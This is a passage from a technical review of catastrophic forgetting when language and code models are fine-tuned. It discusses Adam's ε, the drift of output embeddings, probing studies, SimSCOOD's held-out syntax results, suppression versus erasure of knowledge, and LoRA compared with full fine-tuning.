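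With plain gradient descent, a token that already has a very low probability would hardly move. Most fine-tuning uses Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each weight separately:

step = η · m / (s + ε).

Here m is a running average of the weight's gradient, and s is the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. The small constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero and is unrelated to the ε in the theorem. If the gradients always have the same sign, m and s are about the same size, so the weight moves by nearly the full learning rate even when the gradients are small. For a steady gradient of 10⁻⁷, the step is 91% of the learning rate. Raising ε to 10⁻⁴ would reduce it to 0.1%.

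Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, argue that much of the forgetting in language models comes from this drift. They further trained eight models from four families, with 160 million to 12 billion weights, on 40 million tokens of Korean, without mixing in any earlier data. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on English text and code. Raising ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output layer alone removed 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting in seven of the models. They excluded the smallest model from this range because its training collapsed at the learning rate chosen for it.

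The change requires no extra computation, and most models learned at least as much Korean as before. Results for Pythia-410M were less consistent. The change removed 43.8% of its forgetting over three training runs, but over six it removed 32.7%, and the model learned 7.0% less Korean. The difference in learning was well within the normal variation between runs, but the lower end of the published range is less certain than it appears.

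### How much forgetting does training on code cause?

Han and colleagues also trained models on code and measured how much their loss rose on other kinds of text. The increases are in nats, the unit for loss calculated with natural logarithms.

| Model and amount of code | Rise in loss, default ε | Rise in loss, raised ε | Forgetting removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, 40M tokens | 0.080 | 0.036 | 55.7 |
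| Pythia-1.4B, 40M tokens | 0.083 | 0.039 | 53.1 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, 40M tokens | 0.181 | 0.049 | 72.7 |
| Pythia-410M, 400M tokens | 1.270 | 0.556 | 56.2 |

The last run used a higher learning rate as well as more data. At that rate, training on 40 million tokens of code raised Pythia-410M's loss by 0.325, four times the increase in the first row, and training on the same amount of Korean raised it by about 0.66.

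Han and colleagues attribute the difference between Korean and code to "vocabulary deficiency", the share of positions in the older test text where the correct token occurs fewer than 1,000 times in the new data. For the Pythia models it is 63.2% for Korean, 55.9% for code and 33.9% for mathematics, and forgetting followed the same order in all three models they compared. The measure requires only counting tokens, so a developer can calculate it before training. But it ranks datasets for one model and does not predict how much the model will forget. The experiments also used a lower learning rate for code and mathematics than for Korean, which widened the gaps in forgetting.

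A rise in loss does not necessarily mean that a model has become less capable, so Han and colleagues also ran five standard tests on Pythia-6.9B after training it on mathematics mixed with 1% of older data. The average score fell by 3.21 points with the default optimiser and by 0.52 with a raised ε. Much of this difference comes from LAMBADA, on which the model trained with the raised ε scored four points higher than the original. On the other four tests, the average score fell by about 3.8 points with the default optimiser and 1.7 with the raised ε, so raising ε still helped, but by less than it did across all five tests.

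### Is the forgetting really in those rows?

To find which weights were responsible for the forgetting, Han and colleagues froze one group at a time during the Korean training. Freezing the output-embedding weights with the smallest gradients prevented 31.3% to 51.0% of the forgetting in five models, without reducing what they learned. Freezing the same number of weights in the body of the network, between the input and output embeddings, prevented only 0.4% to 12.3%. Freezing the corresponding input embeddings made almost no difference, as expected, because the embedding row for a token absent from the input receives no gradient.

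This is good evidence that the output embeddings matter, but forgetting also occurs elsewhere. In three of the five models, freezing the body weights that had larger gradients removed even more of the forgetting, between 43.8% and 57.0%, but it also reduced new learning by 13.5% to 40.7%. Developers can protect the output embeddings with little or no loss of new learning, whereas the body seems to use the same weights for old and new abilities.

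The drift largely matches the theory's prediction. In three models trained on Korean, 66% to 81% of the movement in the rows of absent tokens was along a single shared direction, compared with 3% to 13% for common tokens. Yet deleting that shared movement from the finished model left the forgetting almost unchanged, which suggests that the drift is not the direct cause. Han and colleagues suggest that the remaining changes in those rows compensate for the drift during training, so removing it afterwards upsets the balance. Without older data in the mix, none of their attempts to edit the rows after training recovered more than 4.6% of the loss.

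The location of the forgetting also depends on the data. Han and colleagues fine-tuned three models on English instructions, whose vocabulary the models already knew well. Freezing the output embeddings reduced forgetting by at most 2.7% in the two models with separate input and output embeddings. Freezing the feed-forward layers, which process each token's representation separately, reduced it by 28% to 45% in all three. With Korean instructions, raising ε for the output layer again reduced forgetting by 30% to 43%. Freezing the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, reduced it by similar amounts in the two Pythia models, but Han and colleagues leave the reason open.

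A Java model fine-tuned on a company's Java is probably closer to the case of English instructions. Its new data contain most of the tokens it will need, so absent tokens can account for only a small part of the total forgetting. They may still matter if one keyword, such as `else`, is missing. But the pre-trained model often gives `else` a high probability, unlike a typical absent token. Its gradients are therefore large at first, and a higher ε would probably slow the fall in its probability less than it would for a Chinese character or a rare English word. The body of the network can also learn to represent the text before an `else` in a way that makes the keyword improbable, and protecting the output layer would not prevent that.

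### What probes find in code models

In *Towards Efficient Fine-tuning of Pre-trained Code Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined how fine-tuning changes two small 12-layer code models, UniXcoder and GraphCodeBERT. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict properties of the code from the model's frozen representations. If a probe can still predict a property after fine-tuning, the representations still hold that information in a form the probe can use.

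The lexical probe predicts whether a token is an identifier, keyword, operator, number or string. The syntactic probe judges whether a syntax tree with its names and values removed belongs to a given program. The semantic probe looks for programs that solve the same problem in different ways. The structural probe predicts cyclomatic complexity, which measures branching:

M = E − N + 2P.

E and N are the numbers of edges and nodes in the program's control-flow graph, and P is the number of separate parts, normally 1. A method with a single `if` has a complexity of 2, and each further `if` or loop adds 1.

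The table gives the probes' scores for UniXcoder before and after fine-tuning on Python code search. The semantic score is mean average precision, which measures how highly the correct programs rank, and the other scores are accuracies.

| Property | Random representations | Pre-trained | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | 76.14 | 99.98 | 99.95 |
| Syntactic | 64.70 | 95.60 | 95.10 |
| Semantic | 46.10 | 73.25 | 71.55 |
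| Structural | 34.80 | 89.80 | 62.20 |

Shi, Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning preserves most of the properties. Their results support this for three of the four, but the structural probe lost half its advantage over random representations. They suggest that code search has little use for structure. A query such as "average price of all items" doesn't specify how many branches the function should have, so training doesn't reward the model for keeping that information easy to read. A more powerful probe might still find the information, so the drop doesn't prove that the model erased it.

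The probes draw on a weighted mixture of all the layers, and the weights indicate where each property is easiest to read. Lexical information was mostly in the lower layers, syntactic information in layers 4 to 7 and structural information in the last layer. Semantic information was spread across the network.

The researchers then compared the layers without probes. For 5,000 pieces of code, they calculated how similar the model's representations of each pair were, and correlated these similarities before and after fine-tuning. A correlation near 1 means the layer still groups programs in the same way. Across five tasks, including code search, summarization and generation, the correlation stayed above 0.8 in the bottom nine layers and at 0.95 or more in the bottom five. Only the top two layers changed greatly. In the top layer, the correlation fell to 0.5 or less on every task except code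 completion, which resembles UniXcoder's pre-training. This fits the idea that representations change less when the model already does the new task fairly well.

Some of this pattern would appear even if fine-tuning changed every layer's weights equally. Each layer works on the output of the layer below, so its representation reflects changes to its own weights and to those of every layer below it. Still, the result gave Shi, Wang and colleagues a reason to try freezing the lower layers, which saves computation and may also limit forgetting.

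### Do larger and newer models change in the same places?

The general pattern seems to hold for newer models. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) used centred kernel alignment, another measure of whether a layer still arranges its inputs in the same way, to compare four language models before and after fine-tuning. The later layers changed most in every model and on every task.

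Layers may have different roles in models that write code. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) found "concept layers" in the middle of two code models, whose representations changed little when variables were renamed and were similar across programming languages. Information about syntax became easier to read again in the higher layers, where the model has to produce valid code in a particular language. If fine-tuning mainly changes those higher layers, a model could keep its representation of what a program should do but become worse at writing it in an unfamiliar form. That would fit the large losses on held-out syntax in SimSCOOD, but nobody has probed those models to check.

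*Represented but misread* (2026), a study of language models reading ordinary text, gives more direct evidence that a model can keep information and use it differently. It trained probes on base models and applied them to the same models after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. The probes worked almost as well as before on the tokens of the text itself. Averaged over the models, d′ (the distance between two groups of scores, in standard deviations) fell by at most 0.15 at any depth.

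The information at the position where the model forms its answer had changed much more, and in some models it had become worse. The researchers also copied internal states from one version of a model into another to see which affected its answers. In OLMo 2, copying the states of the text tokens had no effect at any layer. From layer 14 onwards, the versions differed in the states after the text, where the model reads the question and prepares its answer. So a wrong answer after training can come from how the model uses a representation that is still intact. The study did not use code, and post-training covers much more than fine-tuning on one narrow task.

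### Do models fail where their representations shift?

Shi, Chen and colleagues compared the internal representations of the original and shifted programs in their tests of five code models. Their main measure, alignment, is the average cosine similarity between matching representations at layer l:

alignmentₗ = (1/|U|) Σᵤ cos(μᵤ,ₗ original, μᵤ,ₗ shifted).

For a renamed or rewritten program, u is the program and the two vectors μ represent its two versions. Programs by new authors or from later dates have no matching originals, so u is instead a class, such as one contest problem, and each μ is the average vector of the programs in that class. An alignment of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction.

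Models tended to fail where their representations changed more. The average alignment was 0.940, or an angle of roughly 20 degrees, in combinations of model, task and shift where every performance measure fell. It was 0.982, or roughly 11 degrees, in the rest.

There are several reasons not to read these correlations as causal. Renaming variables, for example, could affect both numbers independently. It moves a function's vector because the tokens are different, and it makes search harder because the words that matched the query are gone. The researchers never changed alignment while keeping the test programs the same, as a causal test would require.

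The two groups also contain different mixtures of tasks and models. Code search had the lowest alignment of the degraded tasks, at 0.876, and without it the degraded average rises to about 0.964. Degraded combinations with RoBERTa had an average alignment of 0.984, slightly higher than the average for combinations that did not degrade. Yet RoBERTa fell the most of the five models when renaming made Python search harder. Comparing the models is also difficult because the researchers used the vector of a single special token for the three encoders and an average over all tokens for CodeT5 and PLBART.

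The sample is also smaller than it looks. The averages cover 690 and 512 measurements, but each layer counts as a separate measurement, and the layers of one model are closely related. The measurements come from only 60 degraded combinations and 44 others, many of which share a model or a dataset.

Shi, Chen and colleagues also examined CodeBERT before and after fine-tuning in two selected cases. For newer solutions to contest problems, where accuracy did not fall, the measurements for original and shifted programs stayed close together. For Python search with renamed variables, alignment in the last layer fell from about 0.975 before fine-tuning to 0.917 after. This might suggest that fine-tuning damaged a representation that had been robust to changes in variable names.

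But the original representation was almost useless for search. Shi, Wang and colleagues report that CodeBERT's mean reciprocal rank was 0.001 before fine-tuning and 0.694 after. A model that assigns nearly the same vector to every function has high alignment under any change. To rank functions, CodeBERT had to learn to tell them apart, and names helped it do so. At least part of the fall in alignment probably reflects this new skill, which stops working when the names change.

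## Is forgetting the cause of failures on unfamiliar code?

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights and representations, but those changes are not necessarily why it fails on unfamiliar code. Suppose again that a company fine-tunes a model on Java methods without `else`, and the model then fails on a request that requires `else`. This failure has at least four possible explanations.

The model may never have learned to use `else`. That is unlikely for such a common keyword, but it can happen with rarer code, such as the APIs that Weyssow and colleagues kept out of pre-training. Fine-tuning may have erased the knowledge, so that the weights no longer hold it. Or it may have suppressed the knowledge, which the weights still hold but which no longer affects what the model writes. Finally, the model may know `else` as well as ever but have had no practice in applying the new task, turning comments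 into methods, to programs that need it. (A model that relies on a spurious feature can also fail without having lost anything.)

The explanations make different predictions about the model before fine-tuning, about a probe of its internal states afterwards, and about brief retraining.

| Explanation | Before fine-tuning | Probe after fine-tuning | Brief retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned | Can't use `else` even in ordinary Java | Finds nothing, and found nothing before | As slow as for a model that never saw `else` |
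| Erased | Handles the request | No longer finds what it found before | As slow as for a model that never saw `else` |
| Suppressed | Handles the request | Still finds it | Fast, even on ordinary Java |
| No task practice | Uses `else` in ordinary Java but can't do the new task | Still finds it | Fast on examples of the task, little help from ordinary Java |

Only erasure and suppression are forms of forgetting. The difference matters to developers, who can recover a suppressed ability with little effort but have to teach the model an erased one again. Several explanations can be true at once, each accounting for part of a drop in the score.

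### Could SimSCOOD's models still write the missing elements?

Hajipour and colleagues counted how often each fine-tuned model wrote the syntax elements missing from its fine-tuning data, and divided that count by how often the reference programs contain them. They published these ratios as bar charts averaged over five elements, without exact values, so only the broad comparisons are clear. The models still wrote some of the missing elements in both tasks. The ratios were higher in repair than in text-to-code, and higher after LoRA than after full fine-tuning. GraphCodeBERT wrote fewer of the missing elements than the other models in repair.

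The first version of the study, from 2022, also covered translation from C# to Java. The models wrote the missing elements almost as often as they appeared in the reference translations, which Hajipour and colleagues attribute to copying. Elements such as `for` and `||` look the same in both languages. Copying could also explain why the models did better in repair than in text-to-code, since the buggy method usually contains the missing element. A model can copy a `while` without knowing much about loops, so text-to-code is the better test of what it retains. The models also wrote some missing elements in text-to-code, so fine-tuning can't have erased them completely.

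The ratio can make a model look better or worse than it is. It compares totals, so if the references have 60 `else` branches and the model writes 30, the model scores 50% even if all 30 are in the wrong methods. A low ratio, on the other hand, may be harmless if the model wrote equivalent code instead.

Forgetting probably does not explain GraphCodeBERT's relative exact match of 1.30% on held-out syntax, although this looks like the clearest case of it. The model's decoder started from random weights, so it had not learned to write the held-out elements before fine-tuning and could not have forgotten how. Hajipour and colleagues give the same reason for the model producing so few of them. The LoRA result supports this explanation, because the score was still only 2.35% with the encoder's original weights frozen, even though LoRA roughly doubled the same model's score on extreme lengths.

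### What does fast recovery show?

Most scores rose sharply when Hajipour and colleagues returned half of the held-out examples. In the repair task, that was fewer than 800 examples for each syntax element, whereas CodeT5 had learned from about two million functions in pre-training. If fine-tuning had erased what the model knew about `while`, a few hundred examples might be too few to rebuild that knowledge. They could easily be enough if fine-tuning had only suppressed it, or if the model knew the loop but hadn't learned to use it in the new task. Fast recovery therefore fits those two explanations better than erasure.

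Two facts weaken this argument. GraphCodeBERT's decoder, which had not been pre-trained and so had no stored knowledge to draw on, also recovered quickly. And Hajipour and colleagues fine-tuned a new copy of the pre-trained model with the missing examples included from the start, so the examples may have prevented a loss that adding them later could not have repaired. A proper test would continue training the model that failed, using those examples.

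### A missing baseline and a changed claim

The hold-out tables compare fine-tuned models only with each other. They don't show how the same model performed on the same inputs before fine-tuning, so they can't establish that it ever had the ability it supposedly lost. Adding that baseline would have taken some care because CONCODE calls every method `function`. A pre-trained model would be unlikely to follow that convention without being shown it, so its exact match would probably be close to zero regardless of its ability. Code Llama could perhaps have picked up the convention from a few examples in its prompt.

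SimSCOOD's explanation of the failures changed between versions. The 2022 version described a model's ability to write unseen elements as an "inductive bias" from pre-training, and its abstract did not mention forgetting. The abstract of the October 2023 preprint said that fine-tuning can make a model forget pre-training knowledge, and the text called LoRA models "less prone to forgetting". The version published in June 2024 left out both statements, although its two main results tables are the same. It still makes a weaker claim, that LoRA's advantage comes from better use of pre-training knowledge. The published wording is better supported, because SimSCOOD shows that fine-tuned models fail on held-out code but doesn't show why.

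### Fast suppression, slow erasure

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether fine-tuning erases what a model has learned or suppresses it. The main experiments use an artificial grammar, so the researchers know exactly which rules the model learned and which ones fine-tuning left out.

The grammar starts with one symbol, replaces it with a pair of symbols, then replaces each of those with a pair, and continues for four levels to produce a sequence of 16 tokens. The main experiment uses 24 symbols, and at each level every symbol can be replaced by any of six pairs. Luo and colleagues trained a small transformer, with 12.6 million weights, on this grammar for a million steps. They then deleted three of the six pairs for every symbol at every level and continued training on sequences from the reduced grammar. This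 is like fine-tuning a model on code in which every loop uses `for` rather than `while`.

They tracked three things during fine-tuning. The first was how often the model's own sequences used deleted rules. The second was whether it still treated a deleted rule as equivalent to a kept one. For this they took a sequence x, replaced one kept pair with a deleted pair for the same symbol to get x′, and compared the model's internal representations:

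q = (1/d) · average of ĥ(x) · ĥ(x′).

Here ĥ is a standardised list of d numbers, and a q near 1 means the model represents the two sequences similarly. Finally, they measured how well the model predicted an allowed token after a context full of deleted rules.

The share of deleted rules in the output fell quickly from about 50% to near zero. At that point q was still close to 1, and the model could still use deleted rules in the context to predict what came next. Both q and this ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training. Fine-tuning ran for up to ten million steps, ten times as long as pre-training.

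In another test, Luo and colleagues gave the model the first half of a sequence, written partly with deleted rules, and had it generate the rest. The model processed the first half correctly but used almost only kept rules in its continuation. The same thing may be happening when a repair model reads a `while` in the buggy method but doesn't generate one in its fix.

### Why erasure takes longer

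Luo and colleagues attribute the two timescales to two kinds of movement in the weights. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step. After t steps, a weight has moved about ηt if the steps all go in the same direction, but only about η√t if their directions are random. Moving a distance D therefore takes about D/η steps in the same direction or about (D/η)² steps in random directions.

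Across three learning rates (η) from 0.00003 to 0.0003, the time to suppression varied with 1/η and the time to the loss of representations with 1/η². So training steadily, though indirectly, pushes deleted rules out of the output, while their representations decay through accumulated noise. At a tenth of the learning rate, suppression should take ten times as many steps and the loss of representations a hundred times as many, which may be one reason low learning rates cause less forgetting.

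As a further check, they changed the loss to ignore any wrong token whose raw score was more than 8 below the highest. This removed the steady push against tokens the model had already suppressed. Suppression stopped getting deeper, but the representations decayed as before. Pulling the weights back towards their pre-trained values delayed or prevented the decay without slowing suppression. Weight decay, a common setting that pulls weights towards zero, made the representations decay sooner when it was strong enough.

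Fine-tuning also suppressed small patterns before large ones. The time this took grew roughly as m^(ℓ/2), where m is the number of rules kept and ℓ is the pattern's level. With three rules kept, the top level should take about five times (3^1.5) as long to suppress as the bottom one. The formula fits Luo and colleagues' measurements at all four levels, but they can justify it theoretically only for the bottom one. If the same order holds for code, a model might stop writing a keyword that is missing from the fine-tuning data before it stops writing a kind of program that is missing.

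### Is slow relearning proof of erasure?

Luo and colleagues then retrained the network on the full grammar, starting from different points in fine-tuning. They counted the steps until deleted rules made up 45% of its output at each level, close to the original 50%. When retraining started after suppression but before the representations decayed, the network relearned the upper three levels much faster than a new network learned them. Once the representations had gone, only the top level was still faster to relearn.

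Slow relearning can be a sign of deep suppression, so researchers also need a probe before they conclude that the knowledge is gone. In these results, relearning became slower while a probe could still recover the deleted rules almost perfectly, because further fine-tuning had made those rules ever less probable and retraining had more to undo. At the bottom level, relearning always took longer than learning from scratch. These relearning times come from a single run.

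### The same question in French and in Python

In ordinary language, erasure followed suppression much sooner. Luo and colleagues trained a model with 34 million weights on documents that switched at random between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. French almost disappeared from its output well before step 100, and its representations of French began to deteriorate after about that step. When they stopped fine-tuning at about step 100 and retrained the model on both languages, its French returned almost at once. When they waited until step 1,000 or later, the model needed almost as much retraining as one that had only ever seen English.

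A thousand steps here is about 33 million tokens, so erasure can happen within a fine-tuning run of realistic length. In SimSCOOD, Hajipour and colleagues tuned CodeT5 with LoRA for 20 passes over about 97,000 text-to-code examples in batches of 32, or about 60,000 steps. Step counts aren't directly comparable across models, data and learning rates, but SimSCOOD's models may well have trained long enough to erase some knowledge rather than only suppress it.

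The test on code used Qwen2.5-Coder, in versions with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. Luo and colleagues took 835,104 Python files, or 1.95 billion tokens, and used automatic tools to rewrite them in one style without changing what the programs do. One experiment restricted indentation to four spaces. The other restricted string formatting to f-strings, the last of these three equivalent forms:

```python
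"Total: %d" % total
"Total: {}".format(total)
f"Total: {total}"
```

They updated all the weights for 30,000 steps, about one pass over the data. They measured how often the models still wrote in the removed styles and how well the models predicted code in those styles. They also compared the models' representations of ordinary and shuffled code, since a model that represents the two alike no longer captures token order. They plot the results without giving the numbers, and say that the two timescales separate only "in limited cases". They report no relearning test for these models.

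The evidence for code is therefore thin. Formatting is also an easy case, because the fine-tuning files still contain the same loops, calls and algorithms, and a model that can read four-space indentation needs little extra knowledge to read two-space indentation. The study can separate suppression from erasure, but none of its models had to learn a new task, so it doesn't show how many of SimSCOOD's failures came from a lack of practice with the task.

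### Apparent forgetting in Greek

Other causes can look like forgetting, as a study of human language shows. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) used LoRA to tune models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA to reason in Greek. All 12 of the fine-tuned models they compared showed a loss of 3.0 points on commonsense questions, which looked like catastrophic forgetting. When they asked the same questions in a format that constrained the answer, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points.

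Fine-tuned models lost some points because they often left out the final line that the scoring program reads. The released fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen model scored 83.3% in mathematics, against 92.9% for the original. Among answers that included the line, the scores were 95.8% and 96.0%. Counting only these answers reduced the gap in commonsense only from 6.6 points to 4.0, and it may overstate the fine-tuned model's ability if that model left out the line more often on hard questions. OpenAI's model also lost 3.2 points on general tests in Greek. Most of the apparent loss in mathematics seems to come from these missing lines, but the conclusion that almost nothing was forgotten is a little too strong.

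Kirouane and Petrocheilos also trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the data and some initial weights. The average scores were 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This 7.7-point spread was larger than any effect they had measured from changing the data or training recipe. Hajipour and colleagues report no repeated runs for SimSCOOD, so some of its smaller differences could also be due to the seed.

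### An experiment that could tell the explanations apart

To find out why a model fails without `else`, researchers could compare five versions of one model:

| Version | Pre-training | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | Ordinary Java | None |
| Complete | Ordinary Java | All examples |
| Held-out | Ordinary Java | Examples with `else` removed |
| Rewritten | Ordinary Java | All examples, with each `else` rewritten as equivalent code |
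| Never-saw | Java without `else` | Same as Held-out |

The model has to be small enough to pre-train twice. With a larger model, researchers could instead hold out a library released after the model's pre-training data was collected, but they would have no familiar element to compare it with.

Every version should write methods for the same held-out requests and be scored by the share that pass unit tests, so that correct code without `else` counts. Untuned would need a few examples in its prompt to show it the format. Each version should also continue ordinary Java files from points where the original has an `else`. If Held-out still writes `else` there as often as Untuned does, it has not lost the keyword, and its failures on the task have another cause. The most likely cause is a lack of training on that kind of request. Rewritten can test this because its fine-tuning data includes those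 requests but never contains `else`. If Rewritten passes where Held-out fails, the missing training explains the failures.

For the probe, researchers could train a classifier on each model's internal state just after an `if` block closes, to predict whether an `else` follows in the original file. The surrounding code gives any model some clues, so Never-saw is the right baseline. Accuracy for Held-out close to that for Untuned would mean Held-out has kept the information, while accuracy close to that for Never-saw would suggest erasure.

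The last step is to continue training Held-out, first on a small amount of ordinary Java with `else` and then on task examples with `else`. Suppose Complete passes 60% of the held-out requests and Held-out passes 20%, a loss of 40 points. Suppose also that the ordinary Java with `else` raises Held-out to 45% but Never-saw by only a few points, and that the same amount of Java without `else` doesn't improve Held-out. Then suppression caused roughly 25 points of the loss. If 100 task examples then bring Held-out to 60%, a lack of practice probably caused the other 15 points. If Held-out needs as many examples as Never-saw does, and the probe has also failed, erasure is more likely.

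Differences of this size would not need many repeated runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give the number needed for a 90% chance of detecting a difference Δ at the usual 5% level:

n ≈ 2 · ((1.96 + 1.28) · σ / Δ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation between runs that differ only in their seed. If σ is 5 points, detecting a difference of 15 takes three runs of each version. The researchers should also repeat the tests at several points in fine-tuning, such as after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps, because knowledge that is only suppressed early on may be gone by the end.

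## Does updating fewer weights preserve more?

If a model loses some of its abilities because fine-tuning changes its weights, changing fewer weights might preserve more of those abilities. Developers often do this anyway to save memory or time. Some use LoRA, and others freeze the lower layers of the network and train only the rest.

### A small addition to a large matrix

Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices. Suppose W₀ is one such matrix after pre-training, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Full fine-tuning can change any of its entries. LoRA leaves W₀ as it is and adds a second term to what the matrix does to an input x:

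output = W₀x + (α/r) · BAx.

A has r rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and r columns. The user chooses the rank r, the scaling factor α and which of the model's matrices get this addition. B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as before until training begins. At rank 16, LoRA trains 131,072 weights across A and B, 0.78% as many as the 16,777,216 in W₀.

After training, a developer can add the learned update (α/r)BA to the original weights W₀ and store the sum as a single matrix. Nearly every entry of that matrix may differ from W₀, so "updating fewer weights" describes the training but not necessarily the finished model.

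### Why frozen weights don't keep behaviour fixed

In the simplest LoRA addition, which has rank 1, A is a single row a, B is a single column b, and the addition (ignoring the scaling) is b(a · x). This leaves the output unchanged for inputs perpendicular to a and shifts it along b for all others, with no limit on how far. If a model's internal state has a large component along a whenever an `if` block has just closed, one pair of vectors could be enough to push the state towards a region where `else` gets a low score. The original weights would still hold everything the model had learned about `else`.

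Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, use an approximation that makes the same point. If fine-tuning changes a layer's matrix by ΔW, the resulting rise in the loss on pre-training data is roughly proportional to

½ · average of ‖ΔWx‖²,

where x ranges over the layer's inputs on that data. The number of trained weights doesn't appear. A low-rank change can have a large effect on those inputs, and a change to every weight can have a small one.

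*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) found signs of such changes in trained models. It used singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into directions ranked by how strongly the matrix acts along them. After full fine-tuning, the ten strongest directions in each matrix nearly always resembled directions in the original matrix. After LoRA, some of the strongest were "intruder dimensions", which resembled no direction in the original matrix.

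The researchers tested whether intruder dimensions cause forgetting by weakening the strongest one in each matrix after training. In a version of Llama-2-7B tuned on mathematics, reducing these dimensions to 30% of their original strength removed 33.3% of the rise in pre-training loss and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening original directions of similar strength increased forgetting. This is good evidence that intruder dimensions cause forgetting, but two thirds of the forgetting in that model remained, so the strongest ones were not the only cause.

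Shibaev and colleagues used LoRA to train a 7-billion-weight model to complete Django methods, but it still became much worse at writing whole methods.

### LoRA on held-out code

SimSCOOD compares full fine-tuning with LoRA on code held out of the fine-tuning data. On familiar data, the two methods performed almost equally. CodeT5 exactly matched 22.15% of the text-to-code references after full fine-tuning and 21.65% after LoRA, and the other models differed by even less or slightly favoured LoRA. The table gives LoRA's relative exact match on the held-out regions as a percentage, with its lead over full fine-tuning in brackets, in percentage points. For example, on extreme lengths in text-to-code, CodeT5 kept 24.99% of its baseline with LoRA and none of it with full fine-tuning. The table shows no lead for Code Llama because the researchers tuned it only with LoRA.

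| Task and model | Interior lengths | Extreme lengths | Syntax | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-code, CodeT5 | 66.91 (+12.99) | 24.99 (+24.99) | 34.81 (+18.35) | 51.42 (+19.52) |
| Text-to-code, CodeT5+ | 70.94 (+21.29) | 26.09 (+21.09) | 68.97 (+21.02) | 55.71 (+16.02) |
| Text-to-code, Code Llama | 71.75 | 23.57 | 64.81 | 56.72 |
| Repair, GraphCodeBERT | 87.89 (+4.98) | 74.35 (+36.53) | 2.35 (+1.05) | 69.05 (+8.67) |
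| Repair, CodeT5 | 86.70 (+2.60) | 61.53 (+12.58) | 28.78 (+18.55) | 79.36 (+1.95) |
| Repair, CodeT5+ | 83.39 (+2.69) | 82.39 (+8.95) | 37.14 (+15.73) | 78.67 (+5.02) |
| Repair, Code Llama | 81.70 | 57.69 | 43.70 | 70.14 |

LoRA did better in all 20 comparisons, so the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, but some of the gaps are tiny. For CodeT5 on repair, LoRA's leads of 2.6 points on interior lengths and 2.0 points on meaning probably amount to two or three answers each.

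LoRA still fails badly on extreme lengths, where none of the three text-to-code models kept much more than a quarter of its baseline. Code Llama did no better there than CodeT5, which is about 60 times smaller.

Hajipour and colleagues attribute LoRA's lead to the frozen weights. They added LoRA, at rank 16, only to the query and value matrices in the attention layers, so the output embeddings of CodeT5 and Code Llama stayed fixed. A plausible explanation for the lead is that the row for a missing token couldn't drift as it can under full fine-tuning.

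But retention may explain only part of LoRA's lead. LoRA also stayed ahead in all 20 comparisons after half of each region had been returned, when the property was no longer missing from the data. The relative score may favour LoRA too, because each method is apparently compared with its own baseline. If LoRA learns a difficult region less well when it has all the data, it has less to lose when the region is removed. CodeT5's BLEU scores on extreme lengths in text-to-code fit this explanation. The baseline was 24.08 for full fine-tuning and 23.34 for LoRA, while the held-out scores were almost equal, at 15.09 and 15.23.

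The learning rates could also matter. Hajipour and colleagues used each method's default settings instead of searching for the best ones, and later work has shown that this choice can determine which method performs better.

### Learning less and forgetting less

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) did search for a good learning rate for each method. They trained Llama-2-7B on code in two ways, by continued pre-training on up to 20 billion tokens of Python and by instruction tuning for up to 16 passes over about 110,000 programming questions with answers. They added LoRA to every matrix in the transformer layers, at ranks 16, 64 and 256.

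In continued pre-training, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning reached a pass@1 of 26.3% on HumanEval after 20 billion tokens, while the best LoRA model, at rank 256, reached 22.4%. Full fine-tuning had nearly matched that score after 4 billion tokens. In instruction tuning, LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning, scoring 49.8% against 49.7%, but ranks 16 and 64 scored only 35.8% and 41.7% after four passes over the data.

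To see why low ranks might be too restrictive, Biderman and colleagues counted the directions needed to describe most of the change full fine-tuning made to the weights during continued pre-training. The count was 10 to 100 times a typical LoRA rank. A simpler change might have worked equally well, so this doesn't prove that learning Python requires so many directions.

Forgetting was measured with HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge, which test common sense and school science. After 20 billion tokens of Python, the average score on these tests was 54.5% with full fine-tuning and 61.7% with rank-256 LoRA. After instruction tuning on code, it was 41.4% with full fine-tuning and 50.9% with rank-64 LoRA. Weight decay and dropout, two standard ways to restrain training, did not reduce forgetting the way LoRA did.

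A model that learns less will usually forget less, so it is more useful to compare models that have learned the same amount. Biderman and colleagues plotted learning against forgetting for every model they trained. In continued pre-training on code, full fine-tuning seemed to forget more than LoRA at any HumanEval score both could reach. In instruction tuning on code, LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on HumanEval and forgot less. But in mathematics, the two methods' curves roughly overlapped for much of continued pre-training, and full fine-tuning had the better trade-off in instruction tuning.

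None of the three forgetting tests involves code. A model could keep its common sense but forget Java, or the reverse, and these tests would not detect the difference. The study is therefore good evidence that LoRA can protect general abilities while a model learns to program, but weak evidence about whether it protects the coding knowledge a model needs for unfamiliar programs.

### Does the advantage survive a fairer comparison?

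Shuttleworth and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small encoder, on six classification tasks until LoRA and full fine-tuning scored about the same. LoRA still forgot less, as measured by the rise in loss on pre-training text. But with large learning rates, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. Fixing LoRA's scaling factor α at 8, instead of raising it with the rank, also increased forgetting without changing accuracy on the new task.

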